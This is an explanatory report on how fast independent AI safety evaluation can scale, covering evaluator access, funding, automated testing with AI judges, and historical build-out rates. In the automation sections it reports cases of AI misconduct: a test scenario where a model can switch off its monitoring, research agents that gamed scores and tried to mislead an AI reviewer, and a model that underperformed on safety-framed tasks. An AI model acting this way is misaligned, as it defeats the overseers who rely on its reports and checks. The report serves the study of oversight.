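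In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

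Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Employees may be cautious about talking to evaluators, too. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, evaluators will learn less per hour of work if staff are afraid to talk to them.

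### Auditor laws and the FRONTIER Act

Several governments are trying to turn outside evaluation into a regulated profession. The nonprofit Fathom has proposed that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills based partly on this idea. One sets up a framework for such organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps.

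In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft. Licensed verifiers are a central provision of the bill. OpenAI supports that provision and says it would prefer federal requirements to state ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the California bills. The federal bill's passage is uncertain because President Trump has rejected the case for new AI regulation.

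Licensing could make demand more predictable, which would give evaluators a reason to hire and train people ahead of time. But if a law created demand faster than experienced staff became available, verifiers could meet it by doing shallower work. The number of licensed organisations and completed audits would then rise quickly while the amount of sound evaluation hardly changed.

### Who should pay?

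Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company said in the same announcement that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Anthropic defends the direct payment by saying that the work is urgent and that no settled funding system exists yet.

Critics worry that evaluators have financial reasons to overlook problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report might stop getting work. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will start approving whatever they see. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from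 Enron and overlooked its fraud. They add that evaluators may own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them later, so changing who pays the fee wouldn't remove every conflict of interest.

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes evaluators independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they want embedded evaluators that are not owned or governed by a frontier developer, do no other significant business with one, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may struggle to meet the second condition, since helping companies adopt AI is a large part of its business. A fixed fee would formally meet the third, but if Anthropic could decline to renew the contract, it would have much the same power over Accenture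 as if it paid for good results.

METR shows that an evaluator can operate without developers' money. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, although it accepts free use of their models. Its independence is still disputed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also needs the companies' permission for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

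Government funding has a different weakness, which is that an evaluator could lose its budget for political reasons if the administration dismisses AI's risks. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). A pooled fund, which every developer pays into and an independent board spends, mostly avoids both problems. No single company could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, and the money wouldn't depend on a yearly vote.

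It would also be cheap. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, would raise about $68 million a year, nearly as much as METR raised in its record six months of fundraising. Giving the board the power to assign evaluators and guarantee their access would be harder. Without that power, a company could choose its own evaluator or limit what the evaluator sees, and would have less need to control the money.

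## How much of the evaluation work can AI do?

AI can already run and score most routine behaviour tests for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to have people do it. It is much less reliable at choosing what to test and at working out what a surprising result means. If people keep doing those jobs, automation might raise the output of today's evaluators about tenfold. After that, output would again depend on how quickly the number of experts grows.

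The case for automation rests on a difference in growth rates. METR's staff has grown about 1.3× a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026 and should slow towards 3.3×. Over three years, staff growing 1.3× a year would increase 2.2-fold, while agent capacity growing 3.3× a year would increase 36-fold. If agents did the evaluations on a fixed share of the world's chips, evaluation capacity would grow as fast as the capacity to run agents, and each new model would probably do the work better. But evaluation capacity would grow this fast only if agents could do nearly all of the job and evaluators could trust their verdicts.

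### How Petri and Bloom work

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that automates most steps of a behaviour test. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation. In one example, the tested model has to review a patient's case for a hospital. According to a memo in the files, administrators shut down AI systems that favour expensive treatments. The model can switch off the monitoring.

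A second model, the auditor, acts out the scene by writing the messages, inventing software tools for the tested model and making up the results those tools return. If the tested model refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on up to 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

Anthropic used AI models to evaluate 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models served as both auditors and judges, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each tested model. Across all 14 models, that was 7,770 transcripts. If each was 30,000 tokens long, a person would need about 90 minutes to read one and 11,700 hours to read them all, which would cost $1.7 million at $150 an hour. A judge model could read them all once for about $700, at an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens. Generating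 the conversations would cost extra, but the total would still be far less than the cost of human readers.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to IT Brief Australia, it has also linked Petri to Bloom, which examines a single behaviour in more depth. An evaluator might use Petri to find a suspicious behaviour and Bloom to study it. For very large runs, evaluators can use METR's Hawk instead of building their own software.

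People still need to supply the ideas for Petri's tests and check its results. Anthropic found that models were good at turning one seed instruction into many similar ones but weak at inventing new strategies. Early auditor models asked leading questions or gave up after one refusal, and judge models sometimes made up details of a transcript. Anthropic reduced these problems with better instructions, and newer models have probably improved further. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested.

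The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because many of the scenarios don't try to provoke the behaviour being scored. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. It advises users to check the judge against human-reviewed transcripts before running the judge on a large scale.

### What an AI judge gets wrong

That check matters because an AI judge's errors don't average out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the judge's raw scores are generally biased, and that comparisons between models are even less reliable because the judge may make different errors on different models.

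Rare misbehaviour makes the bias worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, and a judge catches 90% of those cases but also wrongly flags 2% of the good conversations. The judge will report misbehaviour in

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 99\% \approx 2.9\%$$

of conversations, almost three times the true rate.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, 84 of which are right. Model A answers those 84 questions and 4 others correctly, and model B answers the same 84 and 10 others correctly. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and marks all the other answers right. It therefore gives A 96 and B 90, when the true scores are 88 and 94.

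AI judges can rank models wrongly even if they usually agree with people. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' replies, AI judges agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Without further assumptions about the errors, each model's score could be up to 15 points too high or too low. The judges would then be certain to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differed by more than 30 points.

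### Why AI judges can't replace most human labels

Evaluators can correct a judge's bias by having people label a random sample of the same responses. Let $s$ be the human verdict on a response (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's verdict. If the judge scores a large number N of responses, and both people and the judge score another n, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right).$$

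The first term is the judge's average score. The second is the average gap between people's scores and the judge's. If the judge passes 90% of responses but people's pass rate on the sample is 3 points lower than the judge's, the corrected estimate is 87%.

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels this kind of method can save. They found that with unlimited judge scores, the best method makes each human label worth at most

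$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the tested model is at its task. In that case the judge can at most halve the number of human labels. Roughly speaking, such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so a fail from the judge may well be the judge's own mistake.

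Estimating a 90% pass rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 860 human labels. An AI judge no better than the model it evaluates could reduce that to about 430 at best. In experiments with MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the reduction was usually smaller. Judges cut the number of labels by more than half only when they assessed weaker models.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that verdicts are pass or fail, and that the final estimate must be right on average. It also assumes that judging a response is about as hard as producing one. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for one widely used correction method.

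Better judges can save many more labels. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor by which it can reduce the number of labels rises from 2 to 2/ε. A judge with a tenth as many mistakes could reduce the 860 labels to as few as 43. Some safety tests don't need a judge, because software can check whether the model found a hidden string on a target computer.

The limit is a problem for outside evaluators, who often have to test an unreleased model using weaker public ones as judges. It also applies to some very accurate judges when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model responds safely 99% of the time. A judge that is right 98% of the time would still make twice as many mistakes as the model. Even if it caught every unsafe response, it would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about a third.

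But the same judge would be very useful for finding unsafe responses. Out of 100,000 responses, it would flag the 1,000 unsafe ones and 2,000 safe ones, so people could find all the unsafe ones by reading those 3,000. To check that the judge hadn't missed any, they would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged responses. If they read 3,000 of these and found none unsafe, they could be 95% confident that the judge had missed fewer than about 100. In total, they would have read 6,000 responses instead of 100,000.

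### Automated safety research

The strongest evidence that AI can do more than run tests comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them out and sharing their results.

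The best methods reduced all ten failures but eliminated none of them. The improvements carried over to a test the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed one. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably improved it.

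The agents did better on cost. Each used about $4 of AI services an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost $960 per failure, plus the chips used to train the models. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for each eight-hour idea.

However, the agents could make progress only because people had already chosen what to measure. For each failure, the researchers gave the agents three to five tests to improve on and kept another hidden. When agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't generalise. Automated safety research therefore needs more good tests, and Chen and colleagues list creating realistic ones automatically as future work.

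The work was also fast because the experiments were short, each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Some dangerous behaviours may appear only when an agent works for days, in which case 150 attempts would take far longer. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect safety research to slow down relative to capabilities research.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri audits to choose the training data, so the score is weaker evidence than a result on a separate test would be.

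An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. The true number may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some. AI may also put less effort into safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI found the model completed about 10% of the required items on coding tasks framed as safety research and 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

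### Choosing what to work on

Much of an evaluator's work has no score that an AI could try to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

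The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about 10 points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

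The result probably makes the researchers look more consistent than they usually are. They agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and the models had no chance to discuss them. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. The test is good evidence that current models can't replace a panel of experts that has discussed a problem, but weaker evidence that they are worse than one expert making a quick decision.

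*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness on a larger scale. Agents read the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and AI research, then wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Judged against work published in those areas in 2026, the agents were better at finding the general directions than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers pursued. This comparison measures how closely agents match human researchers rather than how good their ideas are, since an unusual proposal could still be a good one.

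Poor judgement is particularly dangerous in safety work because it may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that both people and AI miss, even if no model were trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe.

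In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) sensibly suggests giving AI the tasks whose results anyone can check with a number, which would free researchers to work out how models could cause harm and what to measure. Agents could run the tests, search the transcripts and try out fixes. People would still have to choose which harms to test for, interpret the results and do the tasks that provide a human baseline.

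### How much output automation can add

In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve the hardest cyberattack test the UK's AI Security Institute had yet designed. The institute had spent five months building the test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. If the model had solved it instantly, the whole project would have been less than 1% shorter.

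Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, describes this effect. Suppose AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. Total output then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

However fast the AI is, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − p). The last column of the table gives how long something growing 2.5× a year, like sales of AI computing power, would take to grow by that maximum factor.

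| Share of work AI does | Output if AI is 10× faster | Output if AI is 100× faster | Upper limit | Years of 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× | 0.8 |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× | 5.0 |

Automating 90% of the work would leave evaluators with the other 10%, so the same number of evaluators could produce at most ten times as much. If the need for evaluation grows as fast as new computing capacity, at 2.5× a year, it would absorb that gain in about two and a half years, but whether it will grow that fast is uncertain. If the number of evaluators also grew 1.3× a year, the gain would last about three and a half years.

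Checking the AI's work reduces the gain. If people spend 5% of the original time checking each automated task, the human share of the work rises from 10% to 14.5%, and the upper limit falls from 10× to 6.9×.

The share of the work that needs people can also shrink as models improve. To keep up with 2.5× annual growth without hiring anyone, evaluators would have to cut the human time per evaluation from 10% of its original level to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. They could do this for a while by reusing tests and having AI draft reports, but it would get harder once the remaining time consisted mostly of difficult judgements.

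Amdahl's law also assumes that each evaluation contains the same mix of work as before. In practice, evaluators would do much more of whatever AI sped up. A judge model can read all 7,770 of Petri's transcripts, which no team would pay people to do. Evaluators could therefore learn more from each hour of human work than the formula implies, though extra transcripts won't help if the scenarios leave out the behaviour that matters.

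### Comprehension audits

AI already writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it did most of a task from start to finish while a person supervised. A person can approve work like that without understanding it, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes making development wait for human understanding.

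In a comprehension audit, independent auditors working inside the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They question the people responsible, as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those people may use AI to find and display material, but they have to answer from their own knowledge. At least one of them must understand each important part of the design, the code and the process. They don't have to explain the model's internal behavior, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

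If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. Auditors may prepare with AI's help, but they too have to justify their grades from their own understanding.

The number of audits doesn't have to grow with the amount of AI-written work. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

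$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the company has 200 projects or 20,000. If each audit took two auditors a week, doing 17 every three months would take about three full-time auditors. But they would need to be as skilled as the researchers they question, and evaluators already struggle to hire such people.

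Random audits are much worse at finding rare problems than common ones. If 5% of projects would fail an audit, auditors need to check 90 to have a 99% chance of finding one that fails. If only one project in a thousand has a dangerous flaw, 17 audits have less than a 2% chance of even selecting it. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose some projects based on warning signs, such as very little human review.

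No published safety regime for frontier AI yet requires this kind of proof, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work. A company that adopted it would lose some of the speed it gains from AI. When agents run hundreds of experiments at once, staff could pass only by spending much more time studying the results or by running fewer experiments.

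## Are past infrastructure build-outs a sound guide to how fast oversight can grow?

Past build-outs are a reasonable guide to how fast the routine, automated part of oversight can grow, but a poor guide to the rest. Aircraft factories, railways and cable networks grew 1.6× to 2.6× a year during their booms, largely because the work was repetitive and newcomers could learn it quickly. Oversight bodies that needed long-trained experts usually grew much more slowly, although governments often chose to keep them small. AI evaluation has features of both groups.

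### Predicting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting predicts an outcome from the record of similar cases, without working through the details of the case itself. LessWrong's *Outside view* gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays an average of 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. A student who looked only at when earlier essays got done would probably have made a better forecast than one who planned every step.

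In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) traces the method to a study of public works, where planners' forecasts of demand had been badly wrong. The forecaster picks a class of past cases, lists their outcomes, and estimates where the new case is likely to fall among them.

The forecast depends mostly on which past build-out is used for comparison. If AI evaluation capacity grew 1.7× a year, as fibre networks did in the late 1990s, it would rise 4.9-fold in three years. If it grew about 1.07× a year, like the number of US drug reviewers in the 1990s, it would rise by less than a quarter over the same period.

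A reference class that suits one question may not suit another. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He adds that nuclear materials may become the better comparison. Aviation could well be the right model for the powers an AI regulator needs, but aviation regulators developed over decades alongside the industry, so they are weak evidence of how quickly one could be built from almost nothing.

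A few famous examples also make a poor reference class. Collins reports in *The outside view* a 2012 study of private equity decisions by Lovallo and colleagues, in which taking the outside view worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew. Aircraft, railways and fibre are such analogies. People remember them because they grew so fast, so their growth rates are closer to the best industry has managed than to what is typical.

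### Aircraft, 1940–44

*Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official US Army Air Forces statistics, gives the number of military planes that factories delivered each year.

| Year | Planes | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | – |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2× |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5× |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8× |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1× |

Over the four years, the number of planes produced grew 2.0× a year. The planes also got bigger, so output by weight grew faster, rising 45-fold, or 2.6× a year, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the air forces. The 2.6× rate is close to the recent growth in new AI computing capacity.

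Growth slowed steeply after 1942, which the average does not show. At the 1940 to 1942 growth rate, production in 1944 would have been about 377,000 planes, four times the real number.

Before the Second World War, skilled mechanics built each plane individually and adjusted the parts to fit. An order for fifty planes counted as large. Manufacturers then moved to assembly lines, while the US services and the British agreed on common bolts, pumps, engines and radios. At Boeing's Seattle plant, a B-17 bomber took 35,400 hours of labour in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

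The workforce grew about as fast as output. Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, found that the industry employed at most 100,000 people in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943, so its workforce grew at least 2.2× a year. Most of the new workers could not have learned the whole trade of a 1939 mechanic in time, but they could learn one step of it. A workforce can therefore grow very quickly if employers can break a skilled job into simple ones.

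Converted factories helped too. When the engine industry reached peak employment, car companies managed half of its workers. But conversion could be slow. At Willow Run, Ford set out to build bombers on a full assembly line from the start, and it got into production later than most of its rivals.

The government guaranteed demand, spending almost $45 billion on the programme. It also started early. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes much of the success to new plant built in 1940 and 1941, mostly before the United States entered the war.

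The American aircraft build-out also tolerated a lot of waste. In the summer of 1941 the Air Corps used about a fifth of its new planes for spare parts. Standard models often didn't suit the desert or the Arctic, so the air forces sent finished planes to modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

Managers and engineers were much harder to add than assembly workers. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. One study quoted in *The Production Record* identifies the time needed to build up management as one of the main limits on the expansion.

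Output peaked at 9,086 planes in March 1944. It had halved by July 1945, and in August, when Japan surrendered, employment fell from about 1.2 million to 500,000.

### Railways in the 1840s

During Britain's railway boom in the 1840s, the mileage authorised each year grew much faster than the mileage opened, and the total network grew slowest. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 90 miles in 1843 and 4,540 in 1846, a rise of 3.7× a year (FRED, *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*). Builders opened 192 miles in 1844 and 1,182 in 1848, a rise of 1.6× a year (NBER, *Increases in Length of Railway Line Opened for Traffic for Great Britain*). The whole network grew from 2,148 miles to 5,127 over the same four years, or 1.2× a year (The Peel Web, *Railway expansion*).

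The fastest of these rates measures only permission to build, not actual construction. A count of licences for AI evaluators would similarly leave out how much testing they do.

Money and unskilled labour were plentiful. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, estimates that total railway spending was equivalent, relative to the size of the economy, to $4–5 trillion in the United States today. Almost all of it came from individual investors. In 1847 railway construction employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers.

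These investors had no guarantee of traffic, and they paid for many mistakes. Odlyzko (2016), in *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*, collects estimates of the waste. Samuel Laing, who chaired a railway company, thought about 25% of the cost had been wasted. Robert Stephenson, the leading railway engineer, first estimated 14% to 18% and later about 25%.

Railway share prices peaked in mid-1845, but so much construction was already under way that line openings kept rising for three more years, before falling by 77% between 1848 and 1851. Parliament had approved about 8,000 miles during the boom, and builders completed only about half of that by the early 1850s. The country still had that track after shareholders lost heavily.

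### Optical fibre in the late 1990s

US long-distance carriers installed 1.1 million fibre-kilometres in 1996 and 9.8 million in 2000, according to Lightwave's *After the fall*, so annual installation grew 1.7× a year. A fibre-kilometre is one kilometre of a single glass strand, so a cable with 100 strands adds 100 fibre-kilometres for every kilometre of trench.

Partly for this reason, the boom needed few extra people. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006) reports that US telecommunications employment rose 36% between January 1996 and March 2001, or about 1.06× a year. This figure covers the whole industry, including call centres and telephone repairs, so it understates hiring by the firms that laid cable. Even so, the contrast with the aircraft industry is large.

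New rules and new technology started the telecom boom. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that these changes also made forecasts of the market very uncertain, and the forecasts were badly wrong. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, US long-distance fibre grew about fivefold and better equipment multiplied each strand's capacity by about a hundred, while demand grew only about fourfold.

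Estimates of how much of the network was surplus depended on what analysts counted. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* reported a Merrill Lynch estimate that less than 3% of US fibre capacity was in use. The consultancy TeleChoice counted only fibre that carriers had already connected to equipment, and found that demand had reached 70% of supply on 14 of 22 major routes. Both could be right, since most strands had no equipment attached. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* found that carriers also swapped and leased fibre among themselves, and that the overbuilding looks much more moderate if each carrier's total includes only the routes it owned.

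The carriers cut their installations by 59% in 2001. Shares in communications-equipment makers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, according to the Dallas Fed.

### The inspectors of those railways and aircraft

Two of these industries had dedicated inspectors, so industry and oversight can be compared within the same period and country. *Committee of the Privy Council for trade and plantations 1786-1870* (Sainty, 1974) lists the officers who inspected Britain's railways.

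| Year | Miles of railway | Inspectors | Miles per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 1,498 | 1 | 1,498 |
| 1844 | 2,148 | 2 | 1,074 |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 3 | 1,709 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 2 | 3,311 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 3 | 3,478 |

A fourth inspector arrived in 1867, so the inspectorate grew by about 5% a year over 27 years. One appointment changes the rate a lot when the numbers are this small, but the network had clearly outgrown its inspectors by 1850.

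Money can't explain that. In 1847 the three inspectors' starting salaries totalled £1,400 a year, enough to build about 70 yards of railway at £34,000 per mile, the figure given in a hostile series of letters to *The Times*. The government took its inspectors from the Royal Engineers, an army corps that could surely have spared a few more. In March 1847 a member of Parliament asked why the post of inspector general was empty. According to Hansard's *Inspectors of railways*, the railway commissioner Edward Strutt replied that the law required two officers and that two were doing the job efficiently.

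An oversight body may have grown slowly because its government wanted only limited oversight, so its growth rate doesn't necessarily show how quickly it could have grown.

Wartime aircraft engines are a better example of a real shortage of inspectors. The number of workers in US engine plants rose 21-fold between January 1940 and February 1944. Wright Aeronautical's engine plant at Lockland, Ohio, had earned an "A" rating from the Army, which made the company responsible for its own inspections and left a small Army staff to do spot checks. The company's capable head of inspection left soon after the award.

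In January 1943, Army inspectors complained to a Senate committee about faulty engines. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) describes what followed. Re-inspections typically found about 30% of spare parts outside blueprint tolerances. The Army removed the A rating and doubled the time each engine had to run before delivery. In May, the plant completed 829 of its 1,700 scheduled engines. In July, a general wrote that every rapidly expanding aircraft plant had trouble finding enough trained inspectors.

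The investigation may have been an overreaction. The Navy objected that the lost output was out of proportion to the faults, and the air forces later traced engines that Lockland had built before the crackdown and found that they had performed satisfactorily. But nobody had that evidence in April 1943. Because the Army had too few inspectors, it first trusted the company too much and then had to slow the whole plant down.

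### Four modern oversight bodies

Airport screening grew much faster than other kinds of oversight. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the new Transportation Security Administration a year to put federal screeners in more than 400 airports. Private firms had employed fewer than 20,000 screeners, but the agency had over 50,000 by early 2003. Congress later capped the number at 45,000. The law required only 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job. The quality of screening didn't keep up with the number of screeners, and undercover testers kept getting banned items past them for years.

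The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, opened in 2003 with almost no staff and had several hundred within about three years. It could grow this quickly because it hired experienced auditors, which moved expertise from the audit firms to their regulator without creating much more of it. Growth then slowed, and the board took roughly another decade to reach about 800 staff.

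Drug review expanded gradually. A 1992 US law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. Over the next eight years its review staff grew by about three-quarters, or about 7% a year. The reviewers are doctors, statisticians and other scientists who train for years before the agency hires them. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, so modest growth in staff, combined with firm deadlines, made review much faster. The effect on quality is less clear. Some researchers found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, though the FDA disputed their data.

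Nuclear inspectors also take a long time to train, typically needing a year or more of instruction and supervised work to qualify. In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants, and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 it extended the programme to every operating plant. The commission already had nearly 3,000 staff to draw on, many of them engineers. Plant operators also changed their training and control rooms after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement in safety came from the extra inspectors.

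### COVID-19 testing

COVID-19 testing was a form of checking done mostly by machines. In early March 2020, American laboratories ran at most a few thousand tests a day. They reached about 150,000 a day by mid-April, then increased that tenfold to more than 1.5 million by mid-November, doubling about every two months.

Testing started slowly because the government's first test kits were faulty and other laboratories needed permission to use their own. Once laboratories had a working test and permission to use it, they could run it on machines many already owned, the largest of which could process a few thousand samples a day. The method of copying and detecting genetic material was decades old, and technicians knew how to use it.

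The scarcest input still limited growth. Swabs and chemicals ran short, and in July some patients waited a week or more for results, too late to be of much use in stopping infections.

### Five features compared

The table compares these cases on five features that could explain their speed. Work is standardised when each job closely resembles the last. Legal access is permission to build or inspect. A method is settled when experts agree beforehand on how to do the job and what counts as a pass.

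| Case | Growth a year | Standardised work | Training | Equipment replaces people | Legal access | Settled method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2.0× (planes), 2.6× (weight) | yes, after conversion | short for most | partly | yes | yes |
| Railway building | 1.6× (miles opened) | mostly | short for most | little | yes, line by line | mostly |
| Optical fibre | 1.7× (installations) | yes | short for most | mostly | yes | yes |
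| COVID-19 tests | 10× in 7 months | yes | short | mostly | yes, after a delay | yes |
| Airport screeners | roughly 3× in a year | yes | 100 hours | partly | yes | yes |
| Audit inspectors | none to several hundred in 3 years | partly | years | little | yes | mostly |
| Drug reviewers | 1.07× | partly | years | little | yes | yes |
| Nuclear inspectors | – | partly | a year or more | little | yes | mostly |
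| Railway inspectors | 1.05× | little | years | no | yes | partly |
| AI evaluation | 1.3× (METR's staff) | automated tests only | often years | partly | mostly voluntary | rarely |

Of the five features, training time fits the growth rates best. In every case where most newcomers could learn the work quickly, growth was at least 1.6× a year. The PCAOB is the only body with long-trained staff that grew very fast, and it relied on a large existing profession. Legal access doesn't distinguish the fast growers from the slow ones, since the slow bodies had it too. However, ten hand-picked cases can't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together, and historians could reasonably score several of the cases differently.

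There is a simple reason why training time matters so much. Suppose each experienced worker can train k newcomers at once, training takes T years, and a fraction a of the staff leaves each year. The workforce can then grow by a factor of at most about

$$g = (1-a)(1+k)^{1/T}$$

a year. If two experienced people can train one newcomer in a year (k = 0.5) and 10% of staff leave, the limit is 1.35×. If training takes two years, it falls to 1.1×. If training takes a month, the limit is over 100×, so something else will hold growth back first.

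High turnover can make this much worse. Aircraft companies had to hire 2,100 workers in 1942 for every 1,000 they added. That was manageable when a recruit needed little training, but an evaluation organization that loses experienced researchers to AI companies also loses the people who would have trained their replacements.

### Why build-out rates might transfer

Much of AI evaluation is software running on chips. Once an evaluator has written a test, copying it costs almost nothing, and the computing power to run it is growing faster than aircraft production did. Laboratories could similarly expand COVID-19 testing by running more samples through machines.

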